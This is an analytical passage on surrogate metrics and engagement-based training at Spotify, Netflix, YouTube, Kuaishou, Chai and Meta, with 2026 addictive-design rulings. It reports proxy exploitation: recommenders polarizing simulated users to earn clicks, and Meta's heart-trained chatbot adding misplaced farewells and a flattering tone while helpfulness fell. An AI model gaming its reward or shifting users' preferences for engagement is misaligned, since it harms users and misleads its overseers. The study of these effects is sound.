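Suppose shows average 1 active day per listener in the first week and 3.5 in total, with standard deviations across shows of 0.3 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.7. A new show averages 1.3 days in its first week. With very many listeners, K is 3.5 and the show's estimated total is 3.5 + 3.5 × 0.3 ≈ 4.6 days. With only 25 listeners, whose first-week active days have a standard deviation of 1.5, K falls to 1.75 and the estimate is about 4.0 days.

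The filter also records how uncertain each estimate is, and the system uses this uncertainty to decide which shows to try, through a method called Thompson sampling. It draws a random value from the probability distribution for each show's value and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with little data sometimes gets a high draw, so the system keeps trying it, but it almost never recommends a show that is clearly poor.

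Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the system's regret, which here means the listening lost by not always recommending the best show. The bound is lower when the mutual information between the early data and the final reward is higher, meaning that the early data remove more of the uncertainty about the reward. If the early data provide no information about the reward, the bound becomes the standard one for Thompson sampling with delayed rewards. The 2023 version of *Impatient Bandits* found that, with enough listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variance in stickiness across shows, and a month explained 95%. For normally distributed quantities, early data that explain a share R² of the variance provide −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits of information, so these figures correspond to 0.5 and 2.2 bits.

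The 2023 version also reports a simulation with real listening data from 200 shows over 180 days. For the first month, a rule that used only whether listeners returned on the second day did about as well as the filter, but then it stopped improving because it had settled on a small set of inferior shows. A system that waited for complete outcomes did badly in the first two months. The filter did almost as well as an oracle that received all 59 days of data immediately. Zhang and colleagues later reported a significant benefit in a large A/B test, and Spotify now uses the approach in production.

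The filter improves on a fixed proxy because it gradually replaces the prediction with real listening data. If a podcast attracted unusual attention by releasing an episode every day in its first week, its estimate would start too high and fall as listeners left. For any group of listeners, this kind of error can last at most 60 days. The filter cannot correct for a difference between days of listening and what people gain from listening.

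### Variety and return visits at Google

Return visits are harder to predict than podcast listening. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, followed two million infrequent users of a large Google platform, and only 2.3% of them became frequent users within five months. Their model used earlier behaviour to predict which users these would be. It had an AUC of 0.69, but this fell to between 0.57 and 0.63 when they compared users with similar initial activity. The best predictors were short gaps between homepage visits and variety in what people consumed.

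They measured variety by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a user's consumption on topic i. Someone who divides their time equally between two topics has an entropy of 0.69, and someone who divides it equally between five has 1.61. Wang and colleagues then changed the reward in a recommender that learns by REINFORCE, the method described earlier:

new reward = old reward × exp(5 × change in entropy)

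Raising a user's entropy by 0.05 increased an item's reward by 28%, and lowering it by the same amount reduced the reward by 22%. In another experiment, an item received eleven times the normal reward if the user soon returned to the homepage and consumed something substantial.

Wang and colleagues argue that a behaviour is more likely to cause frequent visits if it predicts them well across many random resamples of users. This argument is weak because every resample draws from the same population. If free time explains both the variety of content users consume and how often they visit, it will do so in every resample. It is also unclear whether variety in general goes with frequent visits, since the users who became frequent visitors consumed more topics but spread their consumption less evenly across them.

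The live experiments are better evidence. Rewarding variety improved a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visits, and both effects grew during the test. The reward for returning to the homepage also increased visits, mainly among infrequent users, but this result is less informative because returning to the homepage is itself a kind of visit.

YouTube found a similar pattern when it diversified its homepage recommendations. Sigerson and colleagues report that more people watched at least one video a day, and that the effect grew over more than four months. A short test would have underestimated the benefit of variety. It may also miss damage to the training data, because a less varied feed produces less varied engagement for later models to learn from, as the engineering reference site sysdesign-wiki points out.

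### Netflix's proxy rewards and its 200 tests

Netflix wants its members to keep subscribing, but it considers retention impractical as the only training target. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes using a proxy reward instead, which combines several reactions to a recommendation, such as whether the member plays the show, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up. Finishing a series can take weeks, and many members never give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so other models predict the missing reactions from early viewing. Netflix then trains the recommender on a mixture of observed and predicted reactions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward still depends only on what Netflix has already observed, but engineers can understand a reward for finishing a show more easily than a complicated function of early viewing.

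Pan and colleagues also describe a recurring problem in which a model that earns more of the proxy reward in stored data leaves long-term satisfaction flat, or lowers it, in an A/B test. They attribute this to a reward that does not fully match long-term satisfaction, so they refine the reward. An inaccurate reward may do little harm while the model is poor at optimizing it, so improving the model can expose existing errors in the reward.

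Netflix has the most systematic public check of a surrogate for launch decisions. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalization algorithms. They used 14 days of an outcome to predict its daily average over 63 days, and the conclusions from the prediction matched those from the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time. Of the variants Netflix would have approved using the surrogate, 79% had a significant gain after 63 days and none was significantly harmful. The approved variants included 65% of all those with a significant gain.

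These figures fit together if they describe launch decisions and about 96 variants in every 1,000 had a significant gain. Using the surrogate would then lead to 79 launches per 1,000 variants, 62 of them correct, and 34 missed gains. But never launching anything would match the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time, so 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the surrogate is partly predicting data it already includes.

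Even so, the surrogate may be a good choice for Netflix. A team that finds 65% of the good changes needs about 54% more tests to find as many as before, and shortening tests to two weeks can free up far more capacity than that. The absence of harmful launches is also reassuring, at least for harm that appears within 63 days.

Netflix has also used past experiments to build a surrogate, which avoids the confounding in ordinary records. But if chance puts unusually active people in one group of an experiment, that group will do better both early and late. Across many small experiments, the measured early and late effects will therefore be correlated even if no change had any effect. To address this, Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting each experiment's users at random into two halves, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. The true effects are the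 same in both halves, but the chance differences are independent.

### When early and late effects have opposite signs

Most participants in the workshop thought sign reversals were rare. Microsoft, for example, could not find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the other direction. Reversals may seem more common in published work because they make interesting papers. But long experiments are not a random sample, because platforms tend to stop tests with very large early effects, especially bad ones, so nobody learns whether those effects would have reversed.

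More often, an effect keeps its sign but changes in size. A notification badge at Pinterest raised daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The workshop's participants estimated that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users.

Reversals are more common when a platform changes how it ranks content by quality or relevance. When Facebook limited notifications to the most relevant ones, people spent less time on the app at first but more after a year. Sigerson and colleagues also report an early result missing from Goodrow's account of YouTube's tabloid videos. Three weeks after YouTube demoted the videos, watch time was down 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. This supports the explanation that the benefit of the demotion took longer to appear.

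So surrogates seem to work well for most product changes but are less reliable for choosing between content that attracts people now and content they are glad to have seen, which is the choice this history is mostly about. A platform whose surrogate is right in 95% of its tests could still get many of these decisions wrong.

### Training a system to raise the surrogate

A surrogate can fail even if a company has carefully validated it. In one workshop participant's example, a team finds that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Early engagement then rises for a reason that was absent from the experiments that established the relationship.

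This example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a change can raise the share of users with three early sessions through better content or through reminders. Each point gained through content raises retention by 0.2 points, while each point gained through reminders lowers it by 0.1. In past changes, the gains from content and reminders varied independently, with standard deviations of 2 points and 0.5 points. Across those changes, the effect on early sessions has a correlation of 0.93 with the effect on retention, high enough that most companies would be happy to use early sessions as a surrogate. Each additional point of early sessions predicts an increase of 0.18 points in retention.

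The company now trains a system to raise early sessions. Reminders do this more easily than better content, so the system raises early sessions by 10 points, 8 from reminders and 2 from better content. The surrogate predicts that retention will rise by 1.8 points, but it falls by 0.4 (2 × 0.2 − 8 × 0.1 = −0.4). Users respond to content and reminders the same way as before, but the system has changed the mix. Validating the surrogate on ten times as many past changes would not have helped, because the correlation of 0.93 was correct for those changes.

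This is proxy exploitation, and reminders play the role that bait played in the earlier model. As in that model, the delay postpones discovery of the harm, here by 90 days, but does not cause it.

Using a surrogate only to judge finished changes is safer, because engineers usually design a change for some other reason. Some risk remains, because teams learn which changes get approved and have a reason to look for ones that raise the surrogate. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix chose a new surrogate using 123 past tests, selected for their similarity to the tests it wanted to judge in future. Netflix adopted the surrogate and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper. Selecting similar tests is sensible, but newer changes may stop resembling them if teams design for the surrogate. To find out whether the surrogate still predicts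 the long-term outcome, a company has to run some newer changes long enough to observe that outcome.

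## Optimizing return visits, and whether they measure value, 2019 to 2026

Surrogates predict whether people will return to a platform. Companies can also train their recommenders directly on return visits, and some have done so with reinforcement learning. They then use retention both to train the ranking and to judge its success. This is an improvement if people return mainly because the platform is worth their time, but they may also return out of habit or because their friends are there.

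### How a feed gets credit for a return visit

Reinforcement learning needs a description of the situation (the state), a set of choices (the actions) and a numerical reward. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, defined these for the shopping feed of JD.com, a Chinese retailer. The state is the list of items a user has seen so far, along with what the user did about each one and for how long. The action is the next item to show. The reward combines clicks, how far the user scrolls and how soon the user comes back:

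r = w₁ · clicks + w₂ · depth + w₃ · β/v

Here v is the number of days until the next visit and β is a constant. The system estimates the expected sum of the present reward and all later ones, and shows the item for which this sum is highest:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount γ was 0.9. A neural network learns Q by repeatedly moving its estimate for one item towards that item's own reward plus γ times its estimate for the best next item, so credit passes back one item at a time. Suppose a visit ends after three items and a quick return then earns a reward of 1. The value of the third item moves towards 1, the second towards 0.9 and the first towards 0.81. In a visit of 13 items, roughly the average in the JD.com data, the first item would get 28% as much credit as the last. It is impossible to tell from a single visit which item mattered, but over many visits, items that tend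 to precede quick returns end up with higher values.

Because the reward includes the reciprocal of the time between visits, most of the available reward comes from getting frequent visitors to return even more often. Returning after one day instead of two adds β/2, while returning after ten days instead of eleven adds less than β/100.

Zou and colleagues evaluated their system on 17 days of logs, not on live users. They estimated a return gap of 3.90 days, compared with 5.74 for the best competing method. But their estimate for another method was 18.3 days, longer than the 17-day maximum in the data. The estimator adds up weighted averages over the steps of a visit, so its result need not be an ordinary average gap. The figures are better read as a ranking of methods than as days.

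Even the ranking is uncertain, because the logs came from a different recommender. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each recorded visit. For each item shown, they divided the new system's probability of showing it by the old system's, then multiplied these ratios together to get the visit's weight. If the new system is 1.5 times as likely to show each of 13 items, the weight is 1.5¹³, or about 195. They capped the weights at 5 to keep a few visits from dominating, but capped weights do not fully correct for the difference between the two systems.

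### YouTube's horizon of four to ten hours

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) reports live tests on YouTube. The researchers trained one of the models that retrieve candidate videos with REINFORCE, which Christakopoulou and colleagues later used with satisfaction ratings. They write of maximizing "long term satisfaction", but they added up rewards over only four to ten hours, which can include a second visit the same evening but usually not a return the next day.

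Much of their work concerned the same problem with logged data. In one simulation, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old system shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new system learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. It then chooses the best and the worst equally often, 4.5% of the time each, and earns an average reward of 5.5, which is no better than choosing at random. If each example instead gets a weight of

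π(a)/b(a)

where π is the new system's probability of choosing item a and b is the old system's, the new system learns to choose the best item every time.

YouTube shows many videos at once, so the researchers also multiplied this weight by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹, where K is the number of videos the system draws for a page. With K = 16, this factor is about 14 for a video with a 1% chance on each draw, and less than 0.1 for a video with a 30% chance. Training thus stops promoting a video once it is almost certain to appear and leaves room for others. Each row of the table compares one change with the system that preceded it:

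| Change at YouTube | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomized recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
| Correcting for the old system's choices | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjusting the correction for a page of videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Chen and colleagues took the increase in videos viewed as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. They also counted the next change as an improvement, although it slightly reduced the number of videos viewed while increasing watch time. If that number can rise or fall with an improvement, it is a poor guide to enjoyment. Neither test measured retention.

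Chen and colleagues' weight covers only the current choice, although later rewards also depend on what the system shows next. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a correction that multiplies the ratios for several consecutive choices, which better reflects how a whole session would unfold under the new system. However, long products of ratios vary enormously, as in the JD.com data, so a longer horizon makes logged data less informative.

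### Kuaishou's ranking for return visits

The most direct use of retention is at Kuaishou, the short-video app. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a reinforcement learning system trained to shorten the gaps between sessions. Its inputs include the user's profile, recent history and candidate videos. The system sets the weights on eight predictions, such as watch time, likes and comments, rather than selecting individual videos. The predictions are combined in a weighted sum, which is how most platforms rank posts. Kuaishou's engineers had previously searched for good weights, while the new system chooses new ones each time a user's app requests six more videos.

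If T₁ is the gap after the current session, T₂ the gap after the next and so on, the system minimizes

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

with γ = 0.95. It applies this discount only between sessions. Within a session there is no discount, so every request gets the same credit for the return that follows. Had the researchers discounted by 0.95 at every request, then after 50 requests the next gap would have had a weight of less than 8%. Even so, the weight on future gaps halves every 13 or 14 sessions, which takes less than five days for someone who opens the app three times a day.

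Giving every request equal credit makes it harder to tell which one influenced a user's return. But the system draws its weights at random from a range around its best estimates, so similar users get somewhat different rankings. If people return sooner on average after rankings that put more weight on comments, the system can learn this from many returns, even though a single return isn't enough to show it.

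People also return for reasons unrelated to the ranking, such as a public holiday. Cai and colleagues therefore divided each gap between visits by the gap they expected for that session. They also trained separate systems for very active and less active users, so that heavy users' habits would not dominate. Because return gaps last hours or days and provide little guidance during training, they added a second reward for two older proxies, watch time and interactions. They justified this on the grounds that such activity correlates positively with quick returns.

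In a live test, Cai and colleagues compared the system with an automated search for weights. After 100 days, users opened the app 0.450% more often. The number of daily users was 0.2% higher, next-day retention 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. The researchers report that even a 0.01% change in retention is statistically significant at Kuaishou's scale. For someone who opens the app five times a day, 0.45% is about one extra opening every six weeks.

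The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then jumped between days 80 and 100, which the paper does not explain. A two-week test would have missed most of the improvement. The frequency of openings rose by more than twice as much as the number of daily users. If that frequency covers everyone in the test group, more than half of its increase came from people opening the app more often on days when they used it.

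The objective rewards shorter gaps between visits. A person who watches for an hour every evening has gaps of 23 hours, while one who checks the app ten times a day has gaps of about two. Dividing by the expected gap reduces this difference between people, but the system still scores better if the first person starts checking as often as the second. Cai and colleagues write that retention "reflects user satisfaction", but they report no satisfaction surveys from the test.

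### The case for trusting return visits

People generally stop using things that do not serve them, and return visits reflect this better than clicks or session length. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, for example, users stay away once sessions do them more harm than good. Facebook's two-year test of a feed with fewer quality terms also supports this, because its users ended up less active than other users. A ranking trained on two-year retention would have captured this loss, unlike one trained on clicks.

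However, users in the same model keep returning until they have lost almost all of the benefit. A return therefore shows that the expected benefit is above zero, but not how large it is.

A renewal at Netflix is better evidence of value than a return visit to a free app, because a person who pays every month has reason to ask whether the service is worth the price. A subscription company also earns nothing directly from an extra hour of viewing, so it has less reason to prolong sessions. But if a film service costs $15 a month, people who value it at $16 and at $60 both renew. Cancelling is strong evidence that a service has disappointed someone, but most subscriptions renew automatically, so a renewal is weak evidence of satisfaction because the customer may have forgotten to cancel.

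### Habit and self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, measured how much people's use of apps differs from what they would choose in advance. They tracked the time about 2,000 American adults with Android phones spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered one randomly chosen group money to use these apps less for three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks afterward, although the apps were just as good as before. This suggests that some of the earlier use was habit.

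Another group got a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use. Nobody paid them to use it, but their time on the apps fell by about 22 minutes a day. Someone who always stuck to their plans would have little need for such a tool. Allcott and colleagues used both results to estimate an economic model, in which self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

The estimate that self-control problems explain 31% of use depends on the model used to produce it and on a sample of people who agreed to let researchers track their phones. It measures time, and the share of visits could be different. That share could be lower if self-control mainly fails after people have opened an app, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, or higher if people check their phones without thinking. The other 69% of use fits the view that people mostly use these apps because they want to.

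But the 31% is an average over all use, and for a ranking trained on retention, the share among the additional visits it produces matters more. That share could be well above 31% if strengthening a habit is the easiest way to get another visit from someone who already opens an app daily. Kuaishou's correction for expected gaps would not solve this problem. It can stop the system from being rewarded for habits people already have, but it would still reward new habits along with new benefits, because both make the gap between visits shorter than predicted.

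A platform can use a holdout group to detect some habits by removing a change after people have used it. Suppose a new ranking increases daily visits by 3%, and a month after everyone has returned to the old ranking, visits are still up 1%. That remaining 1% cannot come from better recommendations today. It could come from habit or from something useful that people found earlier, such as a channel they now follow. Only asking users, or letting them set limits, could help distinguish the two.

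### Using a platform that one would rather nobody used

People can return to platforms they would rather be without because others use them, as well as because they lack self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while others kept theirs. Students wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which suggests that they value both. But they were willing to pay an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram to have other students' accounts deactivated along with their own.

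These answers are consistent if leaving is bad for a student mainly because everyone else stays. A student who leaves alone misses jokes, invitations and news about friends, but would miss much less if everyone else left too. A student whose friends stay may decide, after careful thought, to return every day, so a limit on future use would not help.

Whether return visits measure value for this student depends on what using TikTok is compared with. TikTok is worth $59 to the student compared with being the only one not on it, but it has negative value compared with a campus without TikTok. Judging the platform in hindsight would not settle which comparison to use. Platforms make the first comparison in their experiments, because they change the app for some users while everyone else stays. A change that makes it worse to be off TikTok could increase everyone's retention even if nobody enjoys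 TikTok more.

This applies less to Netflix or to a podcast app, where a subscriber can leave without losing contact with friends. College students may also depend unusually heavily on what their peers use, so the amounts would probably differ for older adults. The results are strong evidence against treating retention as a measure of value on social networks, but not on every kind of platform.

### Changing the user instead of the recommendation

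A system that adds up later rewards can also gain by changing what people want. Suppose a user has a 50% chance of clicking on any general-interest post. Posts that attack a political party have a 40% chance at first, but after five of them the user's tastes have changed, and the chance rises to 80% and stays there. With a discount of γ per post, the two strategies earn

general interest: 0.5/(1 − γ)

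political attacks: (0.4 + 0.4γ⁵)/(1 − γ)

The attacks yield more discounted clicks when γ is above about 0.76 (γ⁵ > 0.25). With γ = 0.9, the value that Zou and colleagues used, they yield 27% more. A system that considers only the next click never starts showing them, because their initial click rate is 40% and the alternative's is 50%. To learn to show them, a system only needs to find that some early recommendations precede more clicks later. It does not need to represent tastes or intend to change them.

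*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) simulated something similar with political content. Simulated users became more polarized as they saw partisan posts, and polarized users clicked more reliably on posts from their own side. The recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q as described above, and consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations and then show them posts that matched their new views.

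In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to detect preference shifts caused by a recommender before launching it. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then compared the predicted change with a "safe" one, such as how preferences would have developed without the system's interference, and penalized recommenders for departing from it. In their simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement.

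Deciding which preference changes are safe is difficult. A recommender that leads a listener to love jazz has also changed that person's preferences, and few people would call that harm. Asking users does not settle the matter, because someone whose politics have shifted may sincerely approve of the new feed. The recommender would then score well on satisfaction surveys, and the surveys would not show that the shift had happened.

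All of these results come from simulations in which researchers wrote the rules for how users change. They show that a long-horizon learner can find ways to increase its reward by changing users when those rules allow it, but they do not show that any real feed has learned to do this.

Real conditions make it harder for a recommender to gain from changing users' tastes. YouTube's horizon of ten hours leaves little time for such a change to increase the system's reward. Kuaishou's horizon is longer, but for someone with three sessions a day, a benefit that arrives after 60 days counts about one ten-thousandth as much as an immediate one. Its system also sets eight weights rather than choosing topics, and would have to find a small effect in very noisy data. Changes in taste that increase the reward within a few days are a more realistic concern.

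A recommender system can change people's preferences without having learned to do so. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to X's algorithmic feed followed more conservative accounts and moved somewhat to the right politically. This supports the simulations' assumption that a feed can alter its users, but it doesn't show that X's ranking selected posts because they had that effect.

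### Findings on addictive design in 2026

In 2026, lawsuits and official investigations into these systems, usually described as cases about addictive design, produced several findings. The lawsuit in which Goodrow testified ended in March, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The plaintiff had to show only that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. The court told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos she saw, because federal law shields companies from liability for what users post.

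The jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta responsible for 70% of the compensation and YouTube for 30%. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that the punitive damages followed a finding of malice, oppression or fraud. She had alleged that recommendation algorithms, autoplay and constant notifications contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia. Meta blamed difficulties at home. YouTube argued that it was more like television and that she had averaged one minute a day watching its short videos.

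Her lawyers also showed the jury a Meta document reporting that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. That was a very good result by the standard of retention, but Instagram requires users to be at least 13.

The verdict concerns one person, and it does not establish how much of her harm came from ranking rather than from autoplay, endless feeds or notifications. A judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), but it is not final. Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube has also appealed, as ABC News reported.

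The other large American cases about addictive design have mostly ended in settlements, which do not establish whether the allegations were true. In August, Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $18 billion over ten years and agreed to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials*. A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims, ended during jury selection when Snap, the last remaining defendant, also settled, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. New Mexico won two verdicts against Meta, but these concerned sexual exploitation and data privacy, not whether the ranking was addictive.

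In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. It objected to infinite scroll and autoplay, which it said could put users into "autopilot mode", and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll and autoplay over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

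In July the Commission reached a preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook as well. The features it named included personalized recommendation algorithms, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). On 6 November, the EU told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

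Isola (2026) points out in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that "addictive design" still has no precise definition. She argues that it comes from the combination of interface features, user data and algorithms, since an endless feed holds people's attention better when a model predicts what each person will find rewarding. A company ordered to switch off infinite scroll can do so in an afternoon, but changing a recommender trained on return visits is harder. Someone has to decide which visits were compulsive, and the time between sessions doesn't show that.

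## Language models trained on immediate user reactions, 2023 to 2026

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually turn one into a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Annotators are expensive, and their preferences may differ from the public's, so several companies have also used the reactions of their own users. These reactions arrive within seconds or hours, as clicks and likes do.

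### Chai's longer conversations

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to keep more of its users for 30 days. Measuring this directly meant leaving the same people with the same chatbot for a month, so the researchers looked for signals in the conversations that they could measure sooner.

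One signal counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. With that number at two, the last two replies in every conversation counted as failures and all earlier ones as successes. Another signal was whether the user pressed the button to generate a new reply, which people presumably do when they dislike the old one. The researchers also tried star ratings, but 84% of rated messages had the maximum of four stars, and choosing replies likely to get four stars had no clear effect on conversation length.

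Chai did not retrain the chatbot itself on these signals. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw the one that a small reward model scored highest. In a 30-day test, separate groups of new users got reward models with different targets. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | 30-day retention |
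|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All three versions raised retention, so the early signals were useful. But the version that lengthened conversations most, and was narrowly best at reducing regenerated replies, raised retention least. A team that chose among the three by either early measurement would have picked the worst one for retention. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points. If these are standard errors, the gap between the first two rows is about two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

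The paper's abstract gives a different impression by linking a rise of up to 70% in conversation length to a retention gain of more than 30%. The version with that gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The preprint also still has placeholders for some of its results. However, there was a similar pattern with Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. People who had very long sessions with Zo had fewer sessions overall, according to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024). This is only a correlation, and people who have a lot to say at once may differ from those who use a chatbot often.

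### Hearts at Meta

Meta trained the language model itself on a user reaction, the heart that people can leave on a message from the Meta AI chatbot by holding a finger on it (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users leave a heart on about 0.1% of messages.

The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They write that choosing one often begins with "vibes", but they also compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down with retention, defined as activity between days 8 and 14. They controlled for how many prompts and image requests each user made on the first day. A ten-percentage-point higher share of messages with hearts was associated with 1.08 times the odds of retention, compared with 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down.

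These ratios don't show that giving more hearts makes users stay, since people who already like the chatbot are probably more likely both to give hearts and to stay. Ten points is also a huge difference when the average is 0.1% of messages. If 40% of users stay, a ten-point rise in hearts would correspond to retention of about 41.9%. The most successful of Meta's new models raised hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, an increase of 0.028 points, which is less than a three-hundredth of ten points. Even if hearts caused retention at the rate the regression implies, this increase would keep about one extra user in 20,000.

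Next, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, given up to ten turns of the conversation. They used a million examples. A random sample of that size would have contained only about a thousand messages with hearts, so they raised the share to 10%. The reward model had an AUC of 0.85. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. None of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, and this kind of check can stop being valid once a company optimizes the surrogate.

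The researchers then trained three language models on separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, a model wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the one with the highest reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3. Only the weight on hearts varied:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
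|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts in live test, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on the reward model's predictions produced more real hearts. The increase is well supported for the aggressive model, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 37%. For the moderate model, the interval runs from just under 1% to 19%. Both intervals are too narrow because the researchers treated a million prompts as independent, although one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The moderate model's 9.7% gain may therefore not be statistically significant.

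Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, so differences between scores are more meaningful. The reward model learned from pairs of answers using the Bradley-Terry method, in which the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one answer to the other. The aggressive model's loss of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to its answer about 56% of the time. They would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate model's about 52% of the time. Users might not notice these losses in a single conversation.

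Users mostly got a change in tone. Answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot declines to help. The researchers relied on the other two rewards to correct for this.

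### Why the model learned to say goodbye

People often react with a heart when a good conversation is ending. The chatbot's message at that point tends to be a farewell, so the heart is attached to the farewell even though the user may be reacting to earlier answers. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

The reward model's input included the preceding conversation, so it could have learned that a farewell belongs only at the end. But the earlier chatbot probably said goodbye mostly at suitable moments, so the data contained few examples of users reacting badly to a misplaced farewell. Training then made farewells more common in conversations unlike those in the data. In one example, the moderate model answered a greeting with a farewell, saying it had been nice to chat. When someone typed gibberish several times,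 the aggressive model said goodbye each time. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The goodbyes are the most conspicuous exploit, but they explain little of the rise in hearts. Even if adding "bye" had doubled a message's chance of a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by only about 2%. The other 26 percentage points presumably came mainly from the warmer tone. It is harder to judge whether that tone was good for users, because some surely prefer a cheerful chatbot, while others may be rewarding encouragement they would have been better off without. Han and colleagues report hearts for the live tests but not retention, which was part of their reason for choosing hearts.

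Chai's system would have discouraged the same farewells, because it counted the last replies of every conversation as failures, even when the user had just got the right answer and left satisfied. At Meta, such a user would probably have given the final reply a heart. Both companies attributed the user's reaction to one message, although the cause could lie anywhere in the conversation or outside it.

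Comparing two answers to the same message would avoid much of this problem, since an abrupt goodbye would usually lose to a relevant reply. Hearts aren't paired this way, so the researchers tested whether pairing matters by randomly discarding one answer from each pair in an existing set of comparisons. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only 3% less accurate. But because the discarding was random, good and bad answers were equally likely to follow any kind of prompt. Real users are more likely to give hearts at some points in a conversation than at others, whatever the chatbot writes. The experiment didn't include this effect, which had produced the goodbyes.

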